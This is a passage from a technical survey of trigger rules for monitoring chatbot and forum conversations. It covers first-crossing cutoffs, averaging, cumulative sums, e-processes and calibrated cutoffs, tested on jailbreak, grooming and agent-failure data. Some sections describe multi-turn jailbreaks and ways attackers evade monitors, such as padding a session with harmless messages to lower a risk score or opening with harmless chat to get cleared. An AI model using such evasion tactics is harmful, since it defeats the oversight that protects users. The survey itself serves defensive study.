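| Cutoff of 0.6 at both turns | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cutoff of 0.8 at both turns | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Cutoff of 0.8 now, 0.5 at the next turn | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Wait in A, alert in B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

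The higher cutoff handles conversation A correctly but never triggers an alert in conversation B. Lowering the cutoff at the last turn triggers an alert in B, but the result is penalized for a delay that added no information. Only a rule that distinguishes the two conversations reaches 0.25.

In both conversations, the possible next scores average 0.7. This must be true if the score is accurate, because a score expected to rise should already be higher. The conversations differ in how widely the next score may vary, which matters only if the variation could change the decision. Suppose A's next score were either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. The expected losses would be 0.10 and 0.50, which average 0.30, so waiting would not reduce the expected loss even though the score was certain to change.

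The loss from waiting includes the risk that the harm happens before the monitor acts. If there is a 5% chance that the attack arrives with the next message, waiting adds about 0.05 to the expected loss. In A, waiting would still be worthwhile at 5%, but not at 25%.

Differences like the one between A and B arise when the strength of the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. If the first toss lands heads, the probability that the coin favours heads is 75%, and a second toss will take it to 87.5% or 50%. After 99 tosses with 53 heads, the probability is almost the same, 76%, but one more toss will only take it to about 79% or 72%. Conversation A resembles the coin after one toss, and B resembles it after 99.

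*Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time* (2021) treats problems of this kind, and its optimal boundaries depend on time as well as on the probability. Shiryaev's rule has the same difficulty when the distributions before and after the change are unknown. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that the current probability then no longer determines what may happen next, and a constant cutoff on it is no longer optimal. The exact solution is generally hard to compute, which is a practical reason to keep the cutoff anyway. These results suggest that a monitor may need to act differently on a score of 0.7 after two messages than on the same score after forty.

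### False alarms over many turns

Each turn is another chance for a false alarm. If errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 1% per turn gives an 18% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 turns, and a 63% chance over 100. To keep that chance at 5% over 20 turns, the developer would need a cutoff that lowers the rate per turn to about 0.26%.

Errors add up more slowly when they cluster, as they tend to when consecutive scores depend on much of the same text. Suppose a harmless conversation of 20 turns consists of four blocks of five, and either all the scores in a block cross the cutoff or none do. The false alarm rate per turn is still 1%, but the conversation has only four chances of a false alarm, so the rate per conversation falls to 3.9%. With perfectly correlated errors, it would be 1%. A developer therefore can't work out the rate per conversation from the rate per turn alone,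 and has to measure it on whole conversations.

The measured rate is also an average over conversations of different lengths, and a person who spends 100 turns on a novel is much more likely to set off a false alarm than one who spends five on a recipe.

A perfectly accurate score would not accumulate errors in this way. Suppose one conversation in 100 is harmful and the cutoff is 0.7. If the score gives the correct probability of harm when it first crosses the cutoff, at least 70% of the conversations that cross are harmful. Since only 1% of all conversations are harmful, at most 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4% can ever cross, and false alarms can't exceed about 0.4% of conversations, however long they run. A false alarm rate of 18% in this setting would mean that the score is badly wrong when it first crosses the cutoff.

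An ordinary calibration check could miss this problem if it counts turns. If three harmful conversations each spent ten turns above the cutoff and seven harmless ones each spent one, 30 of the 37 turns above the cutoff, or 81%, would come from harmful conversations. But with one alert per conversation, seven of the ten alerts would be false.

### What models learn from the last turn

The score can also fail to measure what the trigger depends on. The best evidence comes from the benchmark by Tran and colleagues, who tested thirteen forecasting models on 19,578 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Half the discussions ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility. The researchers paired each of these with a civil discussion of similar length under the same original post, so a model could not succeed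 by recognising heated topics or long threads. They always hid the last comment from the models.

Accuracy ranged from 62.8% for CRAFT, the oldest model, to 71.0% for Gemma2 9B, and the false alarm rate from 33.2% to 55.5%. The gains from tuning the cutoff were larger than the differences among the four best models, which all scored between 70.0% and 71.0%. Tuning also changed their order. With a cutoff of 0.5, Phi4 14B came first of the four with 69.2%, and Gemma2 came third.

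Tran and colleagues trace the need for tuning to training on discussions only as they stood just before the last comment. For the friendly version of the helmet quarrel, the training data would never include the discussion cut off at turn 3, its most heated point, and labeled "harmless". The model mostly learns to predict whether an attack is about to happen, given how tense the discussion is now. During monitoring, however, it has to predict at every turn whether an attack will ever come, and it has had little training in telling quarrels that will cool down from ones that won't.

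This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Cutoffs above 0.5 are consistent with a model that overrates heated moments, but also with one whose errors are random, because the first-crossing rule acts on the highest of several scores, and the highest score tends to have an upward error. Training on earlier points in the discussion is the obvious remedy, but Tran and colleagues trained only on the last point because previous research had found that it worked best. Earlier points may contain too little information about an outcome many comments later.

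Another of their experiments supports the idea that the models rely heavily on present tension. They gave two models only the latest comment at each turn, and accuracy fell by just 1.0 point for DeBERTaV3-large and 2.3 points for Gemma2. Most of the models' accuracy therefore does not depend on knowing how the discussion developed.

Forecast recovery, the share of correct reversals after an alert minus the share of incorrect ones, showed a much clearer difference. On the Reddit data, it was positive for all thirteen models, from +0.4 points for BERT-large to +4.9 for CRAFT. On a smaller set of Wikipedia discussions, it ranged from −1.6 to +1.8. Without the earlier comments, recovery on the Reddit data fell from +1.1 to −3.5 for DeBERTaV3-large and from +1.8 to −4.7 for Gemma2.

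Tran and colleagues prove that recovery equals the accuracy of judging each discussion by its last score minus the accuracy of the first-crossing rule at the same cutoff. Gemma2 would therefore have been right in 72.8% of cases if only its last score had counted, and CRAFT in 67.7% instead of 62.8%. A live monitor could not achieve these gains in full, because nobody can tell during a discussion which score will be the last, and an alert at the end gives little warning. The gains still show that later scores are often a better guide than the first crossing.

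The opposite holds for a classifier that reads only the latest comment. The restricted Gemma2 would have had an accuracy of 64.0% if judged by its last score, compared with the 68.7% it reached with the first-crossing rule. Its last score doesn't reflect an insult five comments earlier, but if that insult triggered an alert, the first-crossing rule keeps the alert in place. The rule thus gives such a classifier a crude memory, but it discards information when the classifier already takes the whole discussion into account.

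The score had dropped below the cutoff by the end for about 49% of Gemma2's false alarms, compared with 17% of its correct alerts. Based on these published shares, the estimated chance that a discussion was harmless rose from 31% after an alert to 56% if the score then fell below the cutoff and stayed there until the end. That is a substantial increase, but cancelling every such alert would still have lost almost four correct alerts for every five false ones it removed.

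### Harm spread over many turns

Some conversations are harmful even though no single turn looks serious. A chatbot user may split a dangerous request into small questions or approach it gradually. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) observe in *TRACE* that defences that judge each message in isolation miss this escalation. The harm amplification that Guo and colleagues study also develops over many turns.

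Wald's likelihood ratios show how much a per-message score can miss. Suppose one user in 100 is harmful, and harmful users are twice as likely as harmless ones to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%. Ten such questions, if they are independent evidence, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and raise the probability to 91%. A classifier that scores each question separately would give 2% ten times. A cutoff low enough to catch this user would also flag everyone who asked even one such question.

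The problem here is partly the classifier, and a fixed cutoff can work if the score reflects the whole conversation. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) measured the difference this can make in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. A *jailbreak* is an attempt to get a chatbot to produce content that its developer has forbidden. In about half of the jailbreaks in their training data, the user claims a respectable purpose for the request, such as journalism or historical research, and each turn may look harmless by itself.

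Two detectors encode each turn separately in the same way. One averages the encoded turns before classifying the conversation. The other has additional layers that relate the turns to each other and can draw on particular words in them. On 14,038 test conversations, averaging gave a recall of 75.6% and a false alarm rate of 4.6%. The additional layers raised recall to 92.1% and lowered the false alarm rate to 2.8%. Both detectors used a fixed cutoff of 0.5, so the gain came entirely from better scores.

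The two detectors being compared combine turns in different ways, and neither applies the first-crossing rule to separate scores for each turn. Hu and colleagues define an alert as occurring at the first crossing, but these results are for whole conversations and do not show how early the better detector would have raised an alert. A score that improves only after the harmful answer has appeared would be of little use for prevention.

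### How much the shape of a conversation adds

If a conversation's direction matters as well as its current tension, its path should help predict its outcome. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tested this in *PSYCHOPASS* on 7,525 attacks against four language models. In each attack, another model began with innocent questions and gradually escalated over at most eight turns. The researchers represented each message as a point in a mathematical space and measured the path through these points, including its length, overall drift and the timing of unusual jumps. They then trained simple classifiers on these measurements to predict which attacks would succeed.

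The first results had an AUROC of 0.991, almost entirely because successful attacks were shorter than failed ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Successful attacks ended as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran for the full eight. Removing the number of turns from the data didn't change the score, because the turn count could still be inferred from the length of the path.

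A live monitor could not use this clue, because after turn 3 every conversation is three turns long, whatever its final length will be. Ozmen and Majumdar therefore repeated the test on the first six turns of attacks that had lasted at least that long, and AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They estimate that length had accounted for about 95% of the squared separation between successes and failures, assuming that the measurements follow normal distributions and that length and shape are independent within each outcome.

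The remaining signal was modest but appeared early. The better of the two classifiers had an AUROC of 0.61 with only the first two turns. Llama Guard 4 12B, an open guard model that judges the content, reached 0.58 on six turns and was no better than chance on four or fewer. This is partly to be expected, since a content filter has little to find before harmful content appears.

An AUROC of 0.70 is a weak basis for an alert. At the setting Ozmen and Majumdar report, their best classifier caught about 68% of the successful attacks, with a precision of 32%. Since 22% of the attacks in this comparison succeeded, it must also have flagged about 40% of the failed ones. The comparison also covers only the successful attacks that lasted six turns or more, about one in eight, and the quickest attacks may follow different paths.

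The experiment used one attack method and compared successful attacks with failed ones. It included no ordinary conversations, so its false alarms were all failed attacks, and the false-alarm rate for harmless users could be much lower or higher. It also measured the path of the text, whereas most triggers receive only the sequence of scores.

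## Rules that use the history of scores

A trigger that receives only scores can use earlier scores as well as the latest one. The simplest rules average recent scores, count how many were high, or add up how far they exceed a normal level. The developer picks the window and the limits by hand, usually after trying several options on held-out data.

### Averages, runs and cumulative sums

Take two invented conversations of four turns. In the slow one, the scores are 0.55, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.62. In the other, they are 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, a single spike. The table applies three rules to both: a cutoff of 0.7 on each score, a cutoff of 0.55 on the mean of the last three scores, and a *cumulative sum* with a limit of 0.6. The cumulative sum starts at zero and follows

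S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + s(t) − d)

where d, the *drift*, is 0.4. A score above 0.4 raises the sum and a score below 0.4 lowers it, but never below zero.

| Conversation and rule | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, single score | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | none |
| Slow, three-turn mean | – | – | 0.58 | 0.60 | turn 3 |
| Slow, cumulative sum | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.75 | turn 4 |
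| Spike, single score | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | turn 2 |
| Spike, three-turn mean | – | – | 0.43 | 0.43 | none |
| Spike, cumulative sum | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | none |

The cutoff catches only the spike, and the other two rules catch only the slow case. No cutoff on single scores could catch the slow case without the spike, because any cutoff low enough to catch 0.62 also catches 0.9. Averaging is the better rule if spikes mostly come from jokes the classifier misreads, but it misses a user who plainly asks, in a single turn, for instructions to make a weapon. A developer who wants to catch both kinds of case can alert when either the cutoff or the averaging rule fires, and accept the false alarms of both.

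Averaging helps only if the developer also lowers the cutoff. A mean can't exceed the highest score in it, so at the same cutoff averaging can remove alerts but never add any. With a cutoff of 0.7, the three-turn mean would miss both conversations. In harmless conversations, averaging partly cancels out random highs and lows, so the developer can lower the cutoff without causing too many false alerts.

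A *persistence* rule requires several high scores in a row. Requiring two consecutive scores above 0.5 would flag the slow conversation at turn 2 but not the spike. One low score resets the count, so a conversation that alternates between 0.9 and 0.4 would never trigger the rule. A rule that instead requires a number of high scores within a window, such as three of the last five, allows for such gaps.

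The mean and the cumulative sum differ most in long conversations. If every score is 0.45, the mean never passes 0.55, but the sum gains 0.05 a turn and passes its limit at turn 13. The drift therefore has to be higher than the average score of harmless conversations, or every long one will end in an alert. The floor at zero is equally important. Without it, ten quiet turns at 0.2 would lower the sum to −2.0, and if the user then turned harmful, with scores of 0.65, the alert would come after eleven turns instead of three.

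Cumulative sums also treat each score as new evidence. A classifier that rereads the whole conversation at each turn may output 0.6 for ten turns because of one insult near the start, and the sum would count that insult ten times. These rules therefore work better with classifiers that score each message separately than with classifiers that already take the history into account.

### Smoothing the scores of single tokens

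The linear probes that guard Anthropic's models produce a score for every token, and Cunningham and colleagues average these scores while training the probes. The smoothed score at token t is

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

where z is the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds of harm, and the window M is 16 tokens. Without averaging, they explain, one token with a spuriously high score could flag a whole answer, whereas text that is really harmful should keep the score high for many tokens. When the probe runs on live text, it uses an *exponential moving average* instead:

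m_t = a · z_t + (1 − a) · m_{t−1}

Here a is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, so older tokens fade gradually.

A single token can still have a large effect on an average of logits if the probe is confident enough. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.1 have a mean probability of 0.55, but the mean of their logits corresponds to a probability of 0.91.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the smoothing on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract help with weapons. With every probe set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, smoothing reduced the share of attacks that succeeded. The best probe combined smoothing with a training method that concentrates on the tokens the probe scores as most suspicious. The experiment compared ways of training a probe, so it is only indirect evidence for smoothing in the trigger.

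Smoothing over sixteen tokens, or roughly a dozen words, delays an alert by about a sentence. Averaging over three turns can delay it until after the harm is done, so evidence from token-level smoothing is a poor guide to how smoothing would affect alerts in a short forum quarrel.

### Counting flagged windows in grooming chats

Delay matters less when conversations are very long, as they are in online grooming, where an adult builds a relationship with a child in order to abuse them. In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) use a language model that repeatedly classifies the latest 50 messages as grooming or not as new messages arrive. The system alerts when the number of positive results among the last ten passes a limit, which they call *skepticism* and set to 5. This rule is meant to prevent a single positive result from setting off an alert that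 might lead to police action.

BERT-base performed best of the three versions of the language model BERT that were tested, with a precision of 82%, a recall of 96% and a median alert after 18 messages. As expected, a higher limit raised precision but lowered recall and delayed alerts. For the two smaller models, a combined measure of accuracy and speed hardly changed between limits of 3 and 7.

The five-out-of-ten rule offers less protection than it appears to. If the window advances one message at a time, neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 messages, and all ten results may depend on the same message. The count filters out wavering in the classifier's results from one window to the next, but it does much less against a misleading message that stays in view for 50 windows.

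The rate of false alarms in full-length harmless chats, the most important number, is also unknown. The grooming chats in the test collection average about 2,000 messages, but the only harmless examples available were short segments averaging 36, so Vogt and colleagues measured precision and recall on segments and only speed on full chats. False alarms accumulate over a chat of 2,000 messages. The groomers' chat partners were adult volunteers posing as children, which may make the conversations unlike real ones.

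Vogt and colleagues never let the system declare a chat safe while messages are still arriving, because a groomer could then get a chat cleared by starting with a long, harmless opening. The floor in the cumulative sum guards against the same tactic. An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* that a fixed counting rule can't adjust to risk as it develops, and train a policy to replace it.

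### Adding up risk over a session

Two proposals from 2026 build a risk score for a whole session with a chatbot. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, designed one for proxies, programs that sit between an application and a language model and check each request without calling another model. The proxy compares each message with lists of suspicious phrases. Each category of phrase has a weight, such as 0.5 for attempts to give the model a new role and 0.3 for false claims of authority, and a turn's score is the sum of the weights it matches. The session's score is

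highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1)

with extra points for steadily rising scores and for repeated, nearly identical messages. The proxy blocks the request at 0.7. Four role-changing messages in a row score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so the proxy blocks them. One weak match in the last of four messages scores 0.3 + 0.11 = 0.41 and passes.

Corll argues for this formula by proving that a weighted average of equal scores is the same however many turns there are. Four turns at 0.5 average 0.5, and so do twenty, so neither would reach the cutoff of 0.7. The proof is correct, but the objection to averaging holds only if the cutoff stays at 0.7, since a cutoff of 0.45 would catch both.

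The formula keeps part of the weakness it is meant to remove, because the share of matching turns is an average. Twenty matches in twenty turns score no higher than four in four. An attacker can also lower the share by adding harmless messages. Four weakly matching messages score 0.75 on their own, but only 0.525 if four harmless messages come first. Corll attributes all 54 missed attacks in the test to low shares of this kind. If the formula were applied from the first message, it would block anyone who opened with one weak match, since one match in one turn is a share of 100%.

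On 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, the formula had a recall of 90.8% and a false alarm rate of 1.2%. The false alarm rate is more informative, because nearly all the harmless conversations were real ones with ChatGPT. Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences sorted into the same categories that the detector looks for, which favours the detector. It caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where the attackers used innocent language. The results are also sensitive to the weights. Raising the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.400 lifted recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a weak match in every turn then scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. That jump probably reflects how Corll built the attacks more than how real attackers behave.

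Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, study what they call conversational risk accumulation, in which every turn looks acceptable but the session as a whole does not. Their hand-built score is

0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance

Drift measures how far the topic has moved from the user's first stated purpose. Disclosure measures how much sensitive information about people and organisations the chatbot has given away so far. Compliance measures whether the chatbot's refusals have become less frequent, by default over the last six turns. Mishra and colleagues point out that the compliance signal can't respond until its window has filled, which is a long wait in the eight-turn sessions they used for testing.

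The combined score performed badly on the 240 test sessions, with an AUROC of 0.598, where guessing gives 0.5. The sessions all had the same length, and the harmless ones covered the same kinds of topic as the harmful ones, so neither length nor topic could be used to tell them apart. The highest drift value in the session had an AUROC of 0.553 and a sliding window over drift had 0.538, and the margins of error overlap. At the setting chosen to catch 90% of harmful sessions, the combined score also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

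A small neural network that received these signals and a few others reached 0.993, and a language model that read the full transcript ranked every session correctly. The templates that generated the sessions may have inflated both results, but the transcripts still contained plenty of evidence that the hand-built score didn't use. The score also did badly partly because some of its signals were poor, which adding up scores can't fix. Harmless sessions about Marie Curie and Alan Turing contained more recognisable names than harmful ones about invented people, so the disclosure signal ranked them the wrong way round. The keyword test for refusals agreed with a guard model on only 11.5% of 200 turns.

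### E-processes and the e-valuator

A developer has to find the limits in all these rules by trial. Sequential tests built on *e-processes* come with a limit that guarantees a maximum false alarm rate. An e-process is a running measure of the evidence against the hypothesis that the conversation is harmless. It behaves like the money of a gambler who bets against that hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 and can't go into debt. If the conversation is harmless, the odds allow no strategy to make a profit on average, so a large fortune is evidence of harm.

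Suppose a classifier gives high scores on 60% of the turns in harmful conversations and 20% of the turns in harmless ones, and that turns are independent. A high score multiplies the fortune by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and a low one by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. In a harmless conversation, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1

so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. If every score above 0.5 counts as high, the slow conversation from the first example takes the fortune to 3, 9, 27 and 81. The spike takes it to 0.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.38.

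By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 1/α in a harmless conversation is at most α. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, the monitor raises the alert when the fortune reaches 20, which happens at turn 3 in the slow conversation. To see why the bound holds, suppose the gambler always quits on reaching 20. If that happened in more than 5% of harmless conversations, the average fortune would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, but the odds keep the average at or below 1 however the gambler decides when to quit. The monitor can therefore check after every turn, for as long as the conversation lasts, without the false alarm rate exceeding 5%.

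The simple version's guarantee makes it slower to react if the first scores are low. Ten low scores shrink the fortune to about 0.001, and it then takes ten high scores in a row to reach 20, instead of the three needed at the start. A cumulative sum avoids this because it can't fall below zero, but that floor also removes the guarantee. On an endless harmless stream, the sum will usually cross its limit eventually.

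Sadhuka and colleagues base their monitor, the e-valuator, on the ratio

M_t = p(s_1, …, s_t | harmful) / p(s_1, …, s_t | harmless)

In their experiments "harmful" means that an AI agent will end with a wrong answer. If the conversation is harmful, the logarithm of this ratio grows at least as fast on average as that of any other e-process, so it should detect harm quickly. The two probabilities are unknown, so the e-valuator estimates their ratio. For each step t, it fits a separate logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, which takes all the scores up to t and predicts the outcome. Bayes' rule turns the prediction into the ratio:

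M_t = odds of harm given the scores so far / odds of harm in the calibration data

If 20% of the calibration conversations are harmful, the base odds are 0.25. If the regression for turn 3 gives a probability of 80%, the odds are 4, and M_3 is 4 / 0.25 = 16, which is below the limit of 20.

Each regression uses the whole sequence of scores, so it doesn't assume that turns are independent. It can learn that harmful conversations often start with low scores, or that a score of 0.7 is weaker evidence of harm at turn 2 than at turn 10. But the method needs calibration data at every length, because the regression for turn 30 can use only conversations that reached turn 30. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred sequences were enough in their tests.

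An estimated ratio is not an exact e-process, so a limit of 1/α may not keep the false alarm rate within α. A variant that relied on Ville's inequality produced 41% false alarms when 40% were allowed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The recommended version instead sets the limit from the highest M_t in each harmless calibration sequence and adds a margin to account for the limited sample.

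On HotpotQA, that version of the e-valuator caught 78% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 31%. A single cutoff on the raw score, set by the same procedure, caught 36% with a false alarm rate of 12%, although up to 40% was permitted. One probable reason is that the scores came from a language model asked to state a probability in words and figures, and such answers tend to be round numbers. When many sequences share the same highest score, a cutoff has to flag all of them or none. The e-valuator combines several scores into a finer scale, so its false alarm rate can get closer to the limit. Some of its advantage on this dataset may therefore come from the finer scale rather than from the order or persistence of the scores.

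### One calibrated cutoff against the e-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether the extra machinery is worth having. Their monitor uses the first-crossing rule with a single cutoff, and all its sophistication lies in how they choose that cutoff. They take n harmless calibration conversations and compute R̂(c), the share in which a cutoff of c would raise an alarm. For a score that rises with danger, their first method, *conformal risk control*, picks the lowest cutoff that satisfies

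n/(n+1) · R̂(c) + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted false alarm rate. The added 1/(n+1) treats the next conversation as if it were a false alarm, which corrects for the limited sample. The result is a guarantee on average: over many possible calibration sets, the mean false alarm rate is at most ε. A developer who draws an unlucky set can still exceed it.

The second method protects against most unlucky draws. It replaces the corrected share with an upper confidence bound U, a value that the true false alarm rate exceeds with probability at most δ, and picks the lowest cutoff that satisfies

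U(c, n, δ) ≤ ε

The false alarm rate then stays within ε for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets.

The stronger guarantee lowers recall considerably when data are scarce. With 100 harmless conversations and a permitted rate of 10%, conformal risk control allows a cutoff that flags nine of them, since (9 + 1) / 101 is just under 0.1. An exact binomial calculation at 95% confidence would allow only four, and the slightly stricter bound that Schirmer and colleagues use would allow three. Both guarantees assume that the calibration conversations come from the same distribution as the traffic.

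They compared these two cutoffs with two versions of the e-valuator, one with the limit of 1/α and one with a limit set from data. All four received the same scores and calibration data. There were three datasets, which gave four settings because two different models solved the mathematics problems:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 solved problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and got 90% right. A separate model trained to check mathematical reasoning scored each step.
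- Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, solved the same kind of problem and got 26% right.
- FineHarm contains single exchanges with harmful or harmless answers. A small model trained on this dataset scored the answer token by token.
- Anthropic Red Teaming contains conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. Llama Guard, a general guard model, scored each turn.

The false alarm rate stayed within its limit except on Mistral's solutions, where the e-valuator with a threshold of 1/α exceeded permitted rates of 5% and 10%. That version caught the most wrong answers at strict settings, but it did so by raising more false alarms than permitted. The high-probability cutoff and the other e-valuator caught about equally many. Conformal risk control caught more than the high-probability cutoff, as its weaker guarantee would suggest.

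On FineHarm, the two cutoffs caught nearly all the harmful answers, more than any other monitor. On the red-teaming conversations, the e-valuator with a limit set from data caught the largest share, though still less than 80%. In all four settings, the cutoffs raised their correct alarms earlier than the e-valuators did. In mathematics, the cutoffs' alarms came about halfway through the solution, and the e-valuators' alarms came much later.

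Like the average horizon, this measure of delay leaves out the cases a monitor misses, so a monitor that catches more of the difficult cases can look slower. This may explain some of the difference on the red-teaming conversations, where the e-valuator caught more. It is less likely to explain the difference on FineHarm, where the cutoffs caught more and alerted earlier.

Sadhuka and colleagues had found the reverse on mathematics. With a false alarm rate of up to 30% allowed, their e-valuator stopped failing solutions after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for every alternative. They averaged over all failing solutions, presumably counting each missed failure at its full length, so catching more failures would shorten the average. The two studies also differed in the models that solved the problems and scored the steps.

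The quality of the scores may explain more of the disagreement than how either team measured delay. A single accurate score is enough to justify an alert, so waiting for more only delays it, but when scores are noisy, several together are better evidence than the highest one alone. The results fit this pattern. The cutoff did best on FineHarm, with a classifier trained for that dataset, and the e-valuator had the most power on the red-teaming conversations, where the guard model was a general one. However, these are only a few datasets, and nobody has varied the noise in the scores while keeping everything else the same.

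The quality of the scores made a larger difference than the choice of trigger. Schirmer and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiment without the checking model, using as the score the lowest probability that Mistral had given to any token in a step, which requires no second model. With about 30% false alarms allowed, the monitors that used the checking model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while all of those that used the token probabilities caught around half.

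The calibrated cutoff can limit missed detections instead of false alarms. The developer calibrates on harmful conversations and picks the highest cutoff that keeps misses within the limit. Schirmer and colleagues state that the e-valuator can't limit misses. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest that it could if the two hypotheses were swapped, but the swapped test would collect evidence that a conversation is harmless. It would clear conversations instead of raising alerts, which is risky when the next message may be harmful.

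### Cutoffs that vary by turn

Schirmer and colleagues name two main limits of their method. First, a monitor can be no better than its scores, including when an attacker tries to fool the classifier. Second, the method uses the same cutoff at every step, although scores may rise or fall systematically as a conversation goes on. If harmless conversations tend to score 0.2 at turn 2 and 0.5 at turn 30, a single cutoff will be too lenient early or too strict late. They suggest a separate cutoff for each step as future work.

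Setting such cutoffs is straightforward in principle. If the cutoff for turn t flags a share α_t of harmless conversations at that turn, the false alarm rate for whole conversations can't exceed

α_1 + α_2 + … + α_T

however strongly the scores depend on each other. A developer who permits 5% over 20 turns could allow 0.25% at every turn, or spend most of the allowance on the early turns if late alerts are of little use.

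Setting a separate cutoff for each turn takes more data than setting a single cutoff. By Gao's calculation, a developer needs at least 59 harmless conversations to show that a single cutoff meets a 5% limit. Showing with the same confidence that the cutoff for turn 20 flags no more than 0.25% takes at least 1,197, all of which must reach turn 20. A developer can use fewer by restricting the cutoffs to a simple curve, such as 0.6 + 0.2/t, which falls from 0.8 at turn 1 to 0.7 at turn 2 and 0.62 at turn 10. The developer then has two numbers to tune instead of twenty, and can check the whole curve on complete conversations, as with a single cutoff.

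## Deferring an alert when simulated replies suggest recovery

Averages, running sums and e-processes use only what people have already written. A trigger can also estimate what they are likely to write next, and defer an alert if the next reply will probably lower the score. Kim and colleagues built such a trigger for forum discussions, after an experiment in which people did the monitoring.

### How people time their alerts

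Nine university students played a game in which they read Reddit discussions one comment at a time. After each comment, they either revealed the next one or raised an alert, guessing that the discussion would end in a personal attack. Players won a civil discussion by revealing every comment, and a derailed one by raising the alert before revealing the attack. They learned after each discussion whether they had been right, and could compare total scores after each round. After a practice round, each student played two rounds of ten discussions, half of which derailed. Both rounds drew on the same 84 discussions, but no student saw the same discussion in both.

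Each round produced 90 verdicts, 45 of them on harmless discussions. From the first round to the second, false alarms fell from 11 to 7 (24.4% to 15.6%) and correct alerts rose from 22 to 25 (48.9% to 55.6% recall). Accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, roughly matching Gemma2 9B, the strongest forecaster in the benchmark by Tran and colleagues. On the same sample, Gemma2 had a false alarm rate of 36.2%, more than twice the students' second-round rate. But Gemma2 usually catches far more attacks than the students did, with a recall of 76.1% on the full test set.

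The sample suggests that the students raised fewer false alarms than the model. If the 45 verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the students' false alarm rate of 15.6% would run from about 8% to 29%, while the model's rate on the full test set is 34.3%. The true interval is somewhat wider because only nine people produced the verdicts. The sample is too small to show that people improve with practice, since the improvement was only four fewer false alarms and three more correct alerts.

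A lower false alarm rate also doesn't prove better judgement, because a stricter cutoff would lower the model's rate too. On the full test set, the model has a recall of 49.8% when its cutoff is set to give 16.6% false alarms. The students' recall in the second round was about six points higher, a difference of fewer than three of the 45 attacks. In the first round their recall was 48.9%, compared with roughly 63% for the model at a similar false alarm rate. Over both rounds they had 20.0% false alarms and 52.2% recall, while the model has 56.2% recall at 20.2% false alarms. The comparison is rough because the students judged only a small sample of discussions, but it suggests that they differed from the model mainly in being more cautious about raising alarms.

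Kim and colleagues argue that the students also timed their alerts better. The model's score averaged 0.61 when a student raised an alert and 0.72 when the model did, so the students were not just waiting for higher tension. The next score was lower after 61% of the model's alerts, but after only 24% of the students'. Kim and colleagues infer that people recognise when tension is about to pass and wait instead of raising an alert.

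Both differences would partly arise even if people had no such foresight. The model alerts only above its cutoff, so its score is always high when it alerts, whereas a student can alert at any score. Even a student who waits until they see a great deal of tension might alert at a moderate score, because the model measures tension imperfectly. The model is also more likely to alert when random error has raised its score, and such a score tends to fall at the next comment. The students did not see the scores, so their alerts would not coincide with upward errors in the same way.

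A more direct comparison uses only the model's false alarms where a student waited. The score then fell in 78.6% of cases, compared with 71.6% after the model's false alarms overall. With so few discussions, one or two of them probably account for the seven-point gap. The experiment is therefore more useful for suggesting a hypothesis than for supporting it. The test of the deferral rule, which used about 4,000 discussions, is much better evidence.

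### The deferral rule

The rule comes into play only when the score s(t) passes the cutoff c, which is where the first-crossing rule would alert. A language model then writes M possible next comments, and the forecaster scores the discussion again with each of them added in turn. Let K(t) be the number of these M scores that stay at or below the cutoff. The monitor alerts if

s(t) > c and K(t) ≤ L

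and otherwise waits for the real next comment. Kim and colleagues use M = 10 and L = 7, so it takes at least eight calm replies to hold back an alert. With L = 10 the rule would never defer and would be the same as a plain cutoff. With L = 0 a single calm reply would be enough to defer.

A deferral lasts for one comment. When the real reply arrives, the forecaster scores the discussion again, and if the score is still above the cutoff, the monitor simulates ten new replies and decides again. It can defer any number of times in a row. The rule can delay or remove an alert that the cutoff alone would have raised, but it can't add one, so at a given cutoff it can't increase the false alarm rate or recall.

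The simulator is Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model that Kim and colleagues trained further on discussions from the same forum. A simulated reply counts as "calm" if it brings the score below the cutoff, whether the score drops from 0.65 to just under the cutoff or all the way to 0.10.

### Two discussions with the same warning signs

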